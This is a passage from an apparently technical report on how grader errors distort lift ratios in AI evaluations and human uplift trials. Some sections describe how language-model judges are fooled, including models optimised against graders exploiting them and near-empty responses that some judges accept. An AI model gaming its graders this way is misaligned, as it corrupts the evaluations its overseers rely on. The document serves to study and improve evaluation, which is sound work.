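| 0.00001 | 5,000 | 5.40 |

No practical amount of sampling could tell the last two rows apart. Improving the evaluated model would raise the measured ratio, but if both models have the same total rare mass and the grader has the same error rates on both, the ratio cannot exceed the likelihood ratio $r/f$, which is 45 for this grader. An evaluated model that put all its probability on rare valid outputs would reach about 90, because its rare mass would be twice the reference model's.

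Grader errors distort comparisons between two evaluated models less than they distort the lift itself, because both measured ratios have the same denominator. Suppose a second evaluated model has a rare valid mass of 0.10 and a rare invalid mass of 0.40. Its measured ratio would be 9.0, compared with 5.0 for the first model. The second model produces rare valid outputs twice as often as the first, but its measured ratio is only 1.8 times as high. A tester who only wants to rank models against a common reference can therefore tolerate a much higher false positive rate than one who wants to report the lift itself, provided the grader has the same error rates on all the ranked models.

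### How low the false positive rate must be

For a reliable ratio, the false positives accepted from the reference model must be few compared with the valid outputs accepted from it, so that

$$f_0 \ll r_0\,\frac{a_0}{b_0}$$

When almost all of the reference model's rare outputs are invalid, $a_0/b_0$ is close to the valid share. In the main example, the right-hand side is 0.0018. If the grader's false positive rate equals this value, half of the outputs it accepts from the reference model are invalid. To keep the false positives below a tenth of the valid outputs accepted, the false positive rate must be below 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,500.

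| False positive rate for both models | Measured ratio (true ratio 50) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47 |

A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its errors change the measured lift. Cappelleri and Chambers calculate that in a trial where 40% of the control group responds, a false positive rate of 5% would lower a true ratio of 2 only to 1.88. With perfect sensitivity and the same false positive rate, the ratio of 50 in the lift example would fall to 2.8.

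Showing that a grader meets the requirement takes many labelled outputs. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false positives among $n$ invalid outputs is $(1-f)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below a given limit, this chance must be at most 5% when $f$ equals the limit, so $n$ must be at least about 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 labelled invalid outputs with no false positives. If the grader accepts one of them, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

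A grader that only just meets the limit will probably fail this test. One with a true false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000 has a 22% chance of classifying 30,000 invalid outputs without an error. The labels must be nearly perfect too. People who labeled the reference model's rare outputs until they had found 30,000 invalid ones would also come across about 60 valid ones. If they mislabeled three of these as invalid, even a perfect grader would fail, because it would accept all three and appear to have made three false positives.

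The limit for the evaluated model is much easier to meet because its valid mass is 50 times as large as the reference model's. A false positive rate of 1% raises its accepted valid mass by only a tenth, and about 300 labelled invalid outputs are enough to show that the rate is that low. A tester who can label only a fixed number of outputs should therefore label mostly the reference model's rare outputs.

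The requirement can become extreme. In Chattopadhyay's sentence example, the reference model produces an exemplary sentence with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and nearly everything else it writes would count as invalid. If a real grader's false positive rate were also 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, false positives would be about as common as exemplary sentences. Showing that the rate was below this level would take 1.5 × 10¹⁵ labelled sentences, or about 48 million years of labelling at one sentence per second.

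Suppose instead that the tester had a very good grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The measured ratio would be about 9,000 for an expert human, instead of 5 × 10¹⁴, and about 1,100 for GPT-5, instead of 6.25 × 10¹³. The expert's ratio would still be about eight times GPT-5's, but the size of both ratios would depend almost entirely on the grader's false positive rate.

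### Scores between 0 and 1

The same formula applies when the grader gives scores between 0 and 1. Then $r$ is the average score of a model's rare valid outputs and $f$ is the average score of its rare invalid ones, with each output weighted by how often the model produces it. A classifier that gives every invalid output a score of 0.02 distorts the ratio as much as a grader that accepts 2% of them. Even scores this low matter because there are 499 invalid outputs for every valid one among the reference model's rare outputs.

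A classifier calibrated on each model's own rare outputs would not bias the measured lift. But testers often check calibration on outputs pooled from several models, which is not enough to rule out the bias.

Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, high and low. It gives the high score to 90% of valid outputs and 2% of invalid ones, whichever model produced them. A tester pools equal numbers of rare outputs from the two models in the main example, then replaces each score with the fraction of outputs with that score in the pool that are valid. The high score becomes 0.71 and the low score about 0.005.

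| Score | Valid share in the pool | Valid share, reference model | Valid share, evaluated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 71% | 8% | 83% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 1.1% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the pool, but the reference model's rare outputs have an average score of 0.021 and a valid share of only 0.002. For the evaluated model, the average score is 0.081 and the valid share is 0.10. The measured ratio is therefore 3.9, even lower than the 5.0 from accepting the outputs with the high score.

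This is the prior shift described earlier, and a calibration test on the pool cannot detect it. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the Kuiper statistic for testers who average scores instead of counting accepted outputs. The statistic checks calibration over the whole range of scores, but it would show no problem with this classifier if computed on the whole pool.

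The classifier must also be calibrated very precisely on the reference model's own rare outputs. If the average score is 0.012 instead of 0.002, an error of only 0.01, the measured reference mass will be six times too large. The same error in the evaluated model's average score would change its mass by only 10%.

### Ratios and differences

Differences are much less sensitive to false positives than ratios are. If the error rates are equal and both models have the same total rare mass, the difference between the measured masses is

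$$(r-f)\,(a_G-a_0)$$

The factor $r - f$ is Youden's J, the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one. Collot and colleagues derive this result for comparisons of how often two models show some behaviour, such as breaking a safety rule. In the main example J is 0.88, so the grader's errors reduce the true difference of 0.049 by 12%, to 0.043. The same errors reduce the ratio by 90%. In the sildenafil trial, correction raised the difference between the response rates from 0.34 to 0.41 and changed the ratio more than fivefold.

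If the total rare masses differ, the measured difference also includes $f$ times the gap between them. If the evaluated model's rare invalid mass were 0.85 instead of 0.45, the measured difference would rise to 0.051, slightly above the true difference, because the grader would mistakenly accept more invalid outputs.

The choice of grader depends on which of the two a tester wants to measure. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which puts judges in the same order as J does. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, with models that broke a rule in 1% to 50% of their responses. In 75% of these choices, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

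For lift, this advice can lead to the wrong choice. In one of their examples, judge A has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.025, and judge B has a sensitivity of 0.20 and no false positives. Judge A has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.20. In the lift example, the measured ratio would be 1.9 with judge A and 50, the correct value, with judge B.

Judge B produced no false positives on 800 negative examples, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, the lift measured with judge B would be about 5.7. Judge B would still be the better choice for measuring lift, but the tester could not report a lift of 50 with any confidence.

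### The margin condition

Chattopadhyay gives a condition under which false positives disappear as a validity score becomes more accurate. Chattopadhyay states the condition for an agent's internal model of valid futures, but the argument also applies to a classifier with a validity cutoff.

Suppose every rare output has a true validity score, and an output is valid if this score reaches the cutoff $\tau$. The classifier's score differs from the true score by at most $\varepsilon$ on every rare output. For a false positive, the true score must be below $\tau$ and the classifier's score at or above it. The true score can then be at most $\varepsilon$ below the cutoff. All false positives therefore lie in a narrow band just under the cutoff, and their total reference probability cannot exceed that of the band:

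$$\text{false-positive mass under } P_0 \;\le\; m(\varepsilon)$$

Here $m(\varepsilon)$ is an upper limit on the probability that the reference model assigns to rare outputs with true scores in the band. The margin condition requires $m(\varepsilon)$ to approach zero as $\varepsilon$ does. In the simplest case, no outputs have true scores within a gap around the cutoff, so there are no false positives once the error is smaller than the gap.

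Without a gap, the classifier's error may have to be very small. Suppose the band holds a reference probability of $0.5\,\varepsilon$. Then the classifier's score must be within 0.0002 of the true score on every rare output to keep the false positives below 0.0001, which is a tenth of the reference model's valid mass in the main example.

An average error of that size would not be enough. A classifier with an average error of 0.001 could be exactly right on 99.9% of the reference model's rare outputs and give a score of 1 to the remaining 0.1%, which are invalid. Its false positives would have a mass of 0.0005, half the valid mass, and no margin around the cutoff would prevent them.

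Guaranteeing that a classifier is accurate on every output is much harder than achieving a low average error. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) concludes that any method would need impractically many training examples to guarantee such accuracy when the function to be learned may be any ReLU network of a given design. (ReLU networks are built from simple units that output zero for negative inputs.) This result covers the worst case over a whole class of functions, so a particular validity rule might be easier to learn. Testing every output is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

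The uniform bound is sufficient but not necessary for an accurate lift, because a classifier can be badly wrong on some outputs with little effect if both models almost never produce them. A tester can check this by labelling samples of each model's rare outputs, using the amount of labelling worked out above.

The bound also limits false positives only under the reference model, and the evaluated model may be much more likely to produce outputs in the band. In the main example, false positives might have a mass of 0.0001 under the reference model and 0.05 under the evaluated model. If the grader also accepted every valid output, the measured ratio would be 0.10/0.0011, or about 91 instead of 50. The margin condition would hold and the measured reference mass would be only 10% too high, but half of the evaluated model's measured mass would come from invalid outputs.

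## Where learned graders err

In the main example of the previous section, a grader that accepts 2% of invalid outputs reduces the measured lift ratio from its true value of 50 to about 5. Nearly all of that drop comes from errors on the reference model's outputs, so it matters whose outputs a grader misjudges. Tests of language-model judges have found some errors that occur regardless of who wrote the output and others that depend on the author or style. These tests measured preferences, scores or error rates rather than lift, so the effects on lift given here are calculated for the same example, in which the reference model has a rare valid mass of 0.001 and a rare invalid mass of 0.499, and the evaluated model has 0.05 and 0.45.

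### Preference for the judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found it in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When two models judged the same pair of summaries, each tended to favour its own, in which case at least one was wrong. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose as recognition improved.

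Lift depends on error rates, so a preference between two answers doesn't translate directly into lift. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured those rates in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. For 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, they asked twelve judges whether each model's programs met 5,685 criteria, one per unit test, and ran the tests to get the correct answers. They divided each judge's false positive rate on its own programs by its rate on programs from unrelated models.

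The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Qwen3-235B it was 0.83, which is not clearly different from 1. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares a small error rate with a very small one. A strong model's mistakes might be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison within groups of programs about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and was zero in the easiest.

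Suppose a judge accepts 0.1% of invalid outputs from unrelated models and 2% of its own. If the judge is unrelated to both models in the main example, the measured lift ratio is 32, compared with a true ratio of 50. The measured ratio rises to 39 if the judge is the evaluated model and falls to 4.2 if it is the reference model. Testers usually avoid letting a model grade itself, but for lift it matters more to avoid using the reference model or a close relative of it as the judge. When the reference is the evaluated model's own base model, a judge from that family may accept too many invalid outputs from both.

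Current models show self-preference too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the difference. Judges also placed the answers from their own family's two models 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did.

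Rankings and scores gave different pictures of the bias:

| Judge | Own answer ranked higher by | Own answer's score, relative to other judges' (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 positions | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 positions | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 positions | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 positions | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 positions | 0.00 |

Terra ranked its own answers high but gave them lower scores than the other judges did, perhaps because it marks every answer strictly. Lift uses scores, so a bias found in rankings may not affect it. The comparison also shows only that the judges disagree. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review of the answers, so the other seven judges might share an error that Terra does not make.

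### How much of it is really self-preference

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly or less well than a rival model, and recorded how often it voted for its own answer over the rival's. Then they replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and recorded the votes again.

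Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. The rest appeared even when the judge's own answer was not in the pair. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of its vote, 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 22.8 points less than other models' inferior summaries. All of these judges are now old, and Ansari and colleagues did not use this control on newer ones.

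The control changes the explanation for the errors, but a judge that accepts wrong answers from all models is no better for measuring lift. Equal errors still pull the ratio in the main example towards 1. Only the judge's extra errors on its own answers can raise the ratio, and only when the judge is related to the evaluated model.

Style seems to account for much of the remaining self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list, then judge the choices. Such a set reflects its author's habits but has no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had chosen each set. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false.

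In the medical study, by contrast, naming the authors slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. Both studies show that hiding names does not prevent self-preference when the text itself has a recognisable style.

The strength and direction of the bias also vary with the judge. On the Arena Hard benchmark, *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38% to +90%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones, while Roytburg and colleagues found the opposite. A tester therefore can't infer bias from the judge's size and has to measure it for each pair of judge and model.

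### Similar models and shared mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company does not remove the problem, because judges also favour models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

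Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing reference answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it.

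In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked as correct 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. If every correct answer counted as rare and Qwen2.5-7B were the reference, the lift would be 0.24 from the multiple-choice scores and −0.06 from the judge's marks. The two formats differ in difficulty, so 0.24 only approximates the true lift on free-text answers.

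In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

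This matters when testers combine several judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of $n$ is

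$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which gives only 1.4 for these three. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families, which did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

Requiring two judges to agree therefore removes fewer false positives than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two judges that each accept 2% of invalid outputs would both accept the same invalid output 0.04% of the time. If a correlation of 0.56 also applies to their false positives, they would do so 1.1% of the time, far above the limit of about 0.02% calculated earlier for the main example.

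Weaker judges make different mistakes from stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier models and 93.3% for the first three. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three judges averaged 71%, but their majority was right on only 68%. The mixed panel's majority was right on 71.3%.

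Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the difference between two sets of responses was statistically significant in 79% of samples when each of ten judges' votes was counted as separate evidence, but in only 52% when each pair of responses was counted once.

Even graders of different types may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two types made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

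### Correct answers that the judge gets wrong

A judge without a reference answer can reject a correct answer because it would have answered differently. Kim and colleagues show this in the simplest case, using a judge model's own choices as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, which shared many of its mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones, whose additional correct answers it marked wrong.

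Both errors lower lift when the judge's ability lies between those of the two models. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The other numbers here are invented too:

| | Reference model | Evaluated model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 80 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 36 | 65 |
| Questions that the model and the judge both miss | 26 | 15 |
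| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 15.6 | 9 |
| Answers marked correct | 51.6 | 74 |

If every correct answer counts as rare, the true lift ratio is 2, but the measured ratio is 1.43. The judge misses 15 of the evaluated model's correct answers and only 4 of the reference model's.

A judge that reads a full explanation may recognise a correct answer that it would not have found itself, so this calculation probably exaggerates the effect for written answers. The direction of the error still matters, because lift is meant to reward valid outputs that other models seldom produce. Without false positives, however, a sensitivity of 0.6 for the evaluated model and 0.9 for the reference would reduce a ratio of 50 only to 33. Accepting 2% of the reference model's invalid outputs causes a much larger error.

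### Length and formatting

Judges often give higher marks to longer or more elaborately formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that differed in only one respect and should have tied. In 50 pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. In another 50, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other.

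| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The order of the two answers, which strongly affected older judges, made almost no difference. When one answer was a truncated version of the other, all five judges usually preferred the complete one.

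The evidence on length for newer judges comes from the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. They found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher and scored 0.59 points more out of 5, after allowing for the question, the judge and the author. Longer answers may have been more complete, so this is an upper estimate of the bias. They also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave high scores to long medical answers even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

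The effect on lift depends on whether one model writes longer answers than the other. A gain of 0.59 out of 5 is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a grader is otherwise perfect but adds 0.12 to the score of every long invalid output. If only the evaluated model writes long outputs, the ratio in the main example rises from 50 to about 103. If both models do, the ratio falls to 1.7, because almost all of the reference model's rare outputs are invalid.

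A fixed rarity cutoff makes this worse because longer outputs fall below it more often. The grader's average error will therefore be larger on rare outputs than on a random sample. Confident wording might also earn undeserved credit, but neither study varied it separately from length and formatting.

### Outputs unlike the calibration set

Lift depends on outputs that the reference model rarely produces, so a grader can be well calibrated on ordinary outputs but unreliable on the ones that determine lift. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether a calibration carries over from one system to another. They collected five systems' answers to 4,961 prompts and calibrated a judge's scores on one system's answers to match those of a stronger standard. The calibration also worked for a near-copy of that system, a more capable model and a version with a different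 prompt. It failed for a system set up to be unhelpful, whose calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average.

GPT-5's judgments were the standard, so the experiment shows how well one model's judgments can predict another's. The failure is still relevant because the outputs that caused it had a kind of flaw that was absent from the calibration data. A random calibration set would also contain few of the outputs that matter most, which are both rare and valid. A sample of 500 outputs from the reference model has only a 39% chance of including even one.

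A judge's reliability can depend on which model wrote the solutions, even when the questions are the same. Fiedler measured Youden's J, which is zero for a grader no better than chance, for the judge Gemma 4 31B. On biology questions, J was 0.53 for solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for solutions by Gemma 3 12B, which is from the same family as the judge. On mathematics questions, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, a difference well within the margin of error. The family relationship can't fully explain the biology result, because Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar gap, with J values of 0.38 and 0.09.

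### Training or selecting against the grader

Optimising a language model against a grader makes the grader less reliable on that model's outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model (a model trained to score answers) as the true standard and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

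Selection can have this effect even without training. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of valid outputs and 2% of invalid ones, and a developer releases only the outputs the grader accepts. If the same grader then evaluates the released outputs, it accepts all of them, including the invalid ones, so its false positive rate rises from 2% to 100%.

| Valid share before selection | Invalid share after selection | Share that the same grader accepts |
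|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 100% |
| 1% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 100% |

The selection does improve the outputs. In the second row, it raises the valid share from 1% to 31%, but the grader labels 100% of the selected outputs valid. The grader overstates quality most on the hardest prompts. Because the reference model's outputs don't go through the same selection, this error raises the lift. Evaluating with a different grader helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first grader's.

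*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an extreme case in which some judges accept responses with almost no content. A reference model might hardly ever write such responses, but a model trained against one of these judges could learn to write them often, which would raise its lift. A simple check that the response contains an answer would remove most of them.

Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up this kind of failure when a model helps train itself, but they did not test this.

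### Errors in the human labels

Human labels can contain the same errors that judges make. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a request for a title where the reference score was 10 out of 10 for both a suitable title and a long, incoherent text with poems and unrelated instructions. A judge that rewards length would agree with this label, and a better judge would seem wrong. One example doesn't show how common such labels are.

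When people disagree about an output, a mismatch between the grader and the label may not be an error by either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists disagreement among raters as one possible reason why its judges agreed with each other more than with the labels. Other possible reasons are unstated conventions among the raters, overly literal reading by the judges, and similar training data. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

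Random labelling mistakes have little effect on some measurements. When Hossain and colleagues reversed between 1% and 10% of their labels at random, the average correlation between judges' errors moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. Lift is much more sensitive to such mistakes. If people labelled every output in the main example and wrongly accepted 1% of the invalid ones from each model, the measured ratio would be about 9 instead of 50.

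### Where graders agree with people, and what helps

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* found that, on exam-style questions, judges given a reference answer can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The reference also addresses the problem Kim and colleagues found, since the judge no longer has to rely on its own answer.

Agreement is lower for general conversation. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, which has human preferences for pairs of chatbot answers, Soumik's best configuration agreed with people 71% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more than with a minimal prompt. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, ran each comparison in both orders, and called a tie when the two verdicts differed. The same method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, to 69.5%, but did not clearly improve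 GPT-4o's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Rubrics reduce self-preference less than their apparent objectivity suggests. Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed much less self-preference when checking criteria than when choosing between two answers, but about as much as when giving a single score. In the medical study, removing the rubric for 100 of the questions left self-preference almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions. Self-preference also depends on how the criteria are worded and what they cover. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, judges overestimated their own answers more on criteria that described faults, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than on accuracy.

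Panels of judges can reduce self-preference even if they add little accuracy. On instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas, a majority vote of judges from five model families lowered the bias but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues attribute this mainly to including accurate judges and less to mixing families. Discarding criteria on which the judges disagreed also reduced the bias, but the same filter could remove the unusual valid outputs that lift is meant to count.

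Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict has less consistent effects. Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in the Qwen models and on MMLU.

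## Graders in human uplift trials

Human uplift trials compare groups of people instead of models, but most still need a grader. If the grader's errors differ between the groups, a trial can report a benefit that the participants did not get.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to have access to a language model (the AI arm) or not (the control arm), and both arms attempt the same task. If a share $p_T$ of the AI arm and a share $p_C$ of the control arm succeed, the effect is the difference $p_T - p_C$ or the ratio $p_T/p_C$.

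The ratio resembles the lift ratio, with the control arm in place of the reference model. Changing what the control arm is allowed to use can change the result, just as changing the reference model changes the lift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that reports name the comparison condition along with the AI system, the outcome and the population.

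The control arm may also get AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers, and that control participants may use a chatbot after hours. Either could make the measured effect too small.

Random assignment makes the arms similar, on average, in skill, motivation and anything else that existed before the trial. It does not balance the grader's errors, because the grader reads work written after assignment, and access to a model changes how participants write.

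### Grader errors that differ between the arms

Suppose participants write plans, and 10% of the plans in each arm would work. The grader accepts 90% of the workable plans in both arms. It also accepts 5% of the unworkable plans in the control arm and 20% of those in the AI arm, because plans written with AI read better. It therefore accepts 13.5% of the control arm's plans and 27% of the AI arm's. The measured success rate doubles, although the model did not change the share of plans that would work. Recruiting more participants would narrow the confidence interval around this false result without removing the bias.

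The table shows this case and three others, all with invented numbers and a sensitivity of 90%.

| Workable, control arm | Workable, AI arm | False positive rate, control arm | False positive rate, AI arm | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 2 | 0.8 |

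In the last row, the grader distrusts text that sounds like AI, and a real doubling looks like harm.

Answers from the two arms can differ noticeably in length and style. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to models wrote about 38 more words per answer than those without, after adjusting for the participant and the question. The raw averages were 92 words with access and 41 without. The AI-assisted answers also contained more step-by-step lists and expressed more confidence, but were slightly less clear. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants who reported 100% confidence scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without.

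Blinding a grader means hiding which arm each answer came from. Chae and colleagues found that labels alone can change a judge's scores, and hiding the label stops the grader's expectations about AI from affecting the marks through it. But the text is unchanged, so a grader who gives undeserved credit for length will still do so, and the style may still reveal the arm.

Researchers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the arm after marking each answer. If graders guess correctly much more than half the time in a trial with two equal arms, the blinding has partly failed. Marks can still be unfair when the guesses are no better than chance, since a grader can favour long answers without thinking about who wrote them. Rewriting all the answers in one format would remove some of the differences between arms, but the rewriter could also correct mistakes or add new ones.

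Participants know whether they have a model, and this may affect how hard they try. Blinding the grader cannot prevent that.

### Observing whether people succeed

A trial can avoid grading prose by observing whether participants complete the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. They had 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025 to work on five tasks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

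Two couriers who knew the assignments collected the participants' samples but did not assess them. The other staff and the analysts did not know who was in which arm, and they assessed samples from both arms in mixed batches. Most of the measurements came from instruments, and the staff compared them with set criteria. A participant's writing style cannot affect an instrument's reading, so instrument errors should be similar in both arms.

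Someone still has to choose the criteria. After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value because they had given participants too little material to realistically reach the original threshold. They made the change before they learned which arm each participant was in, so they could not choose a threshold that favoured one arm.

The trial was designed mainly to compare what share of each arm completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI arm would have made the two rates almost equal.

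The AI arm had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference on that task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But attendance came after assignment, so randomisation does not fully protect this comparison from bias.

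Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes a moderate loss, no effect and more than a doubling. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps in the tasks, which suggests models helped people get further without always helping them finish. However, the steps are not independent evidence, because the same people had to complete one before reaching the next.

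Participants' own opinions would have been a confusing measure of uplift. Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

### Grading what people write

Hong and colleagues note that published human studies in this field have mostly tested written planning and information retrieval. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists one trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan, with or without Claude, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

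Anthropic reported a later trial in its 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. The rubric had 96 points and 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
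| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

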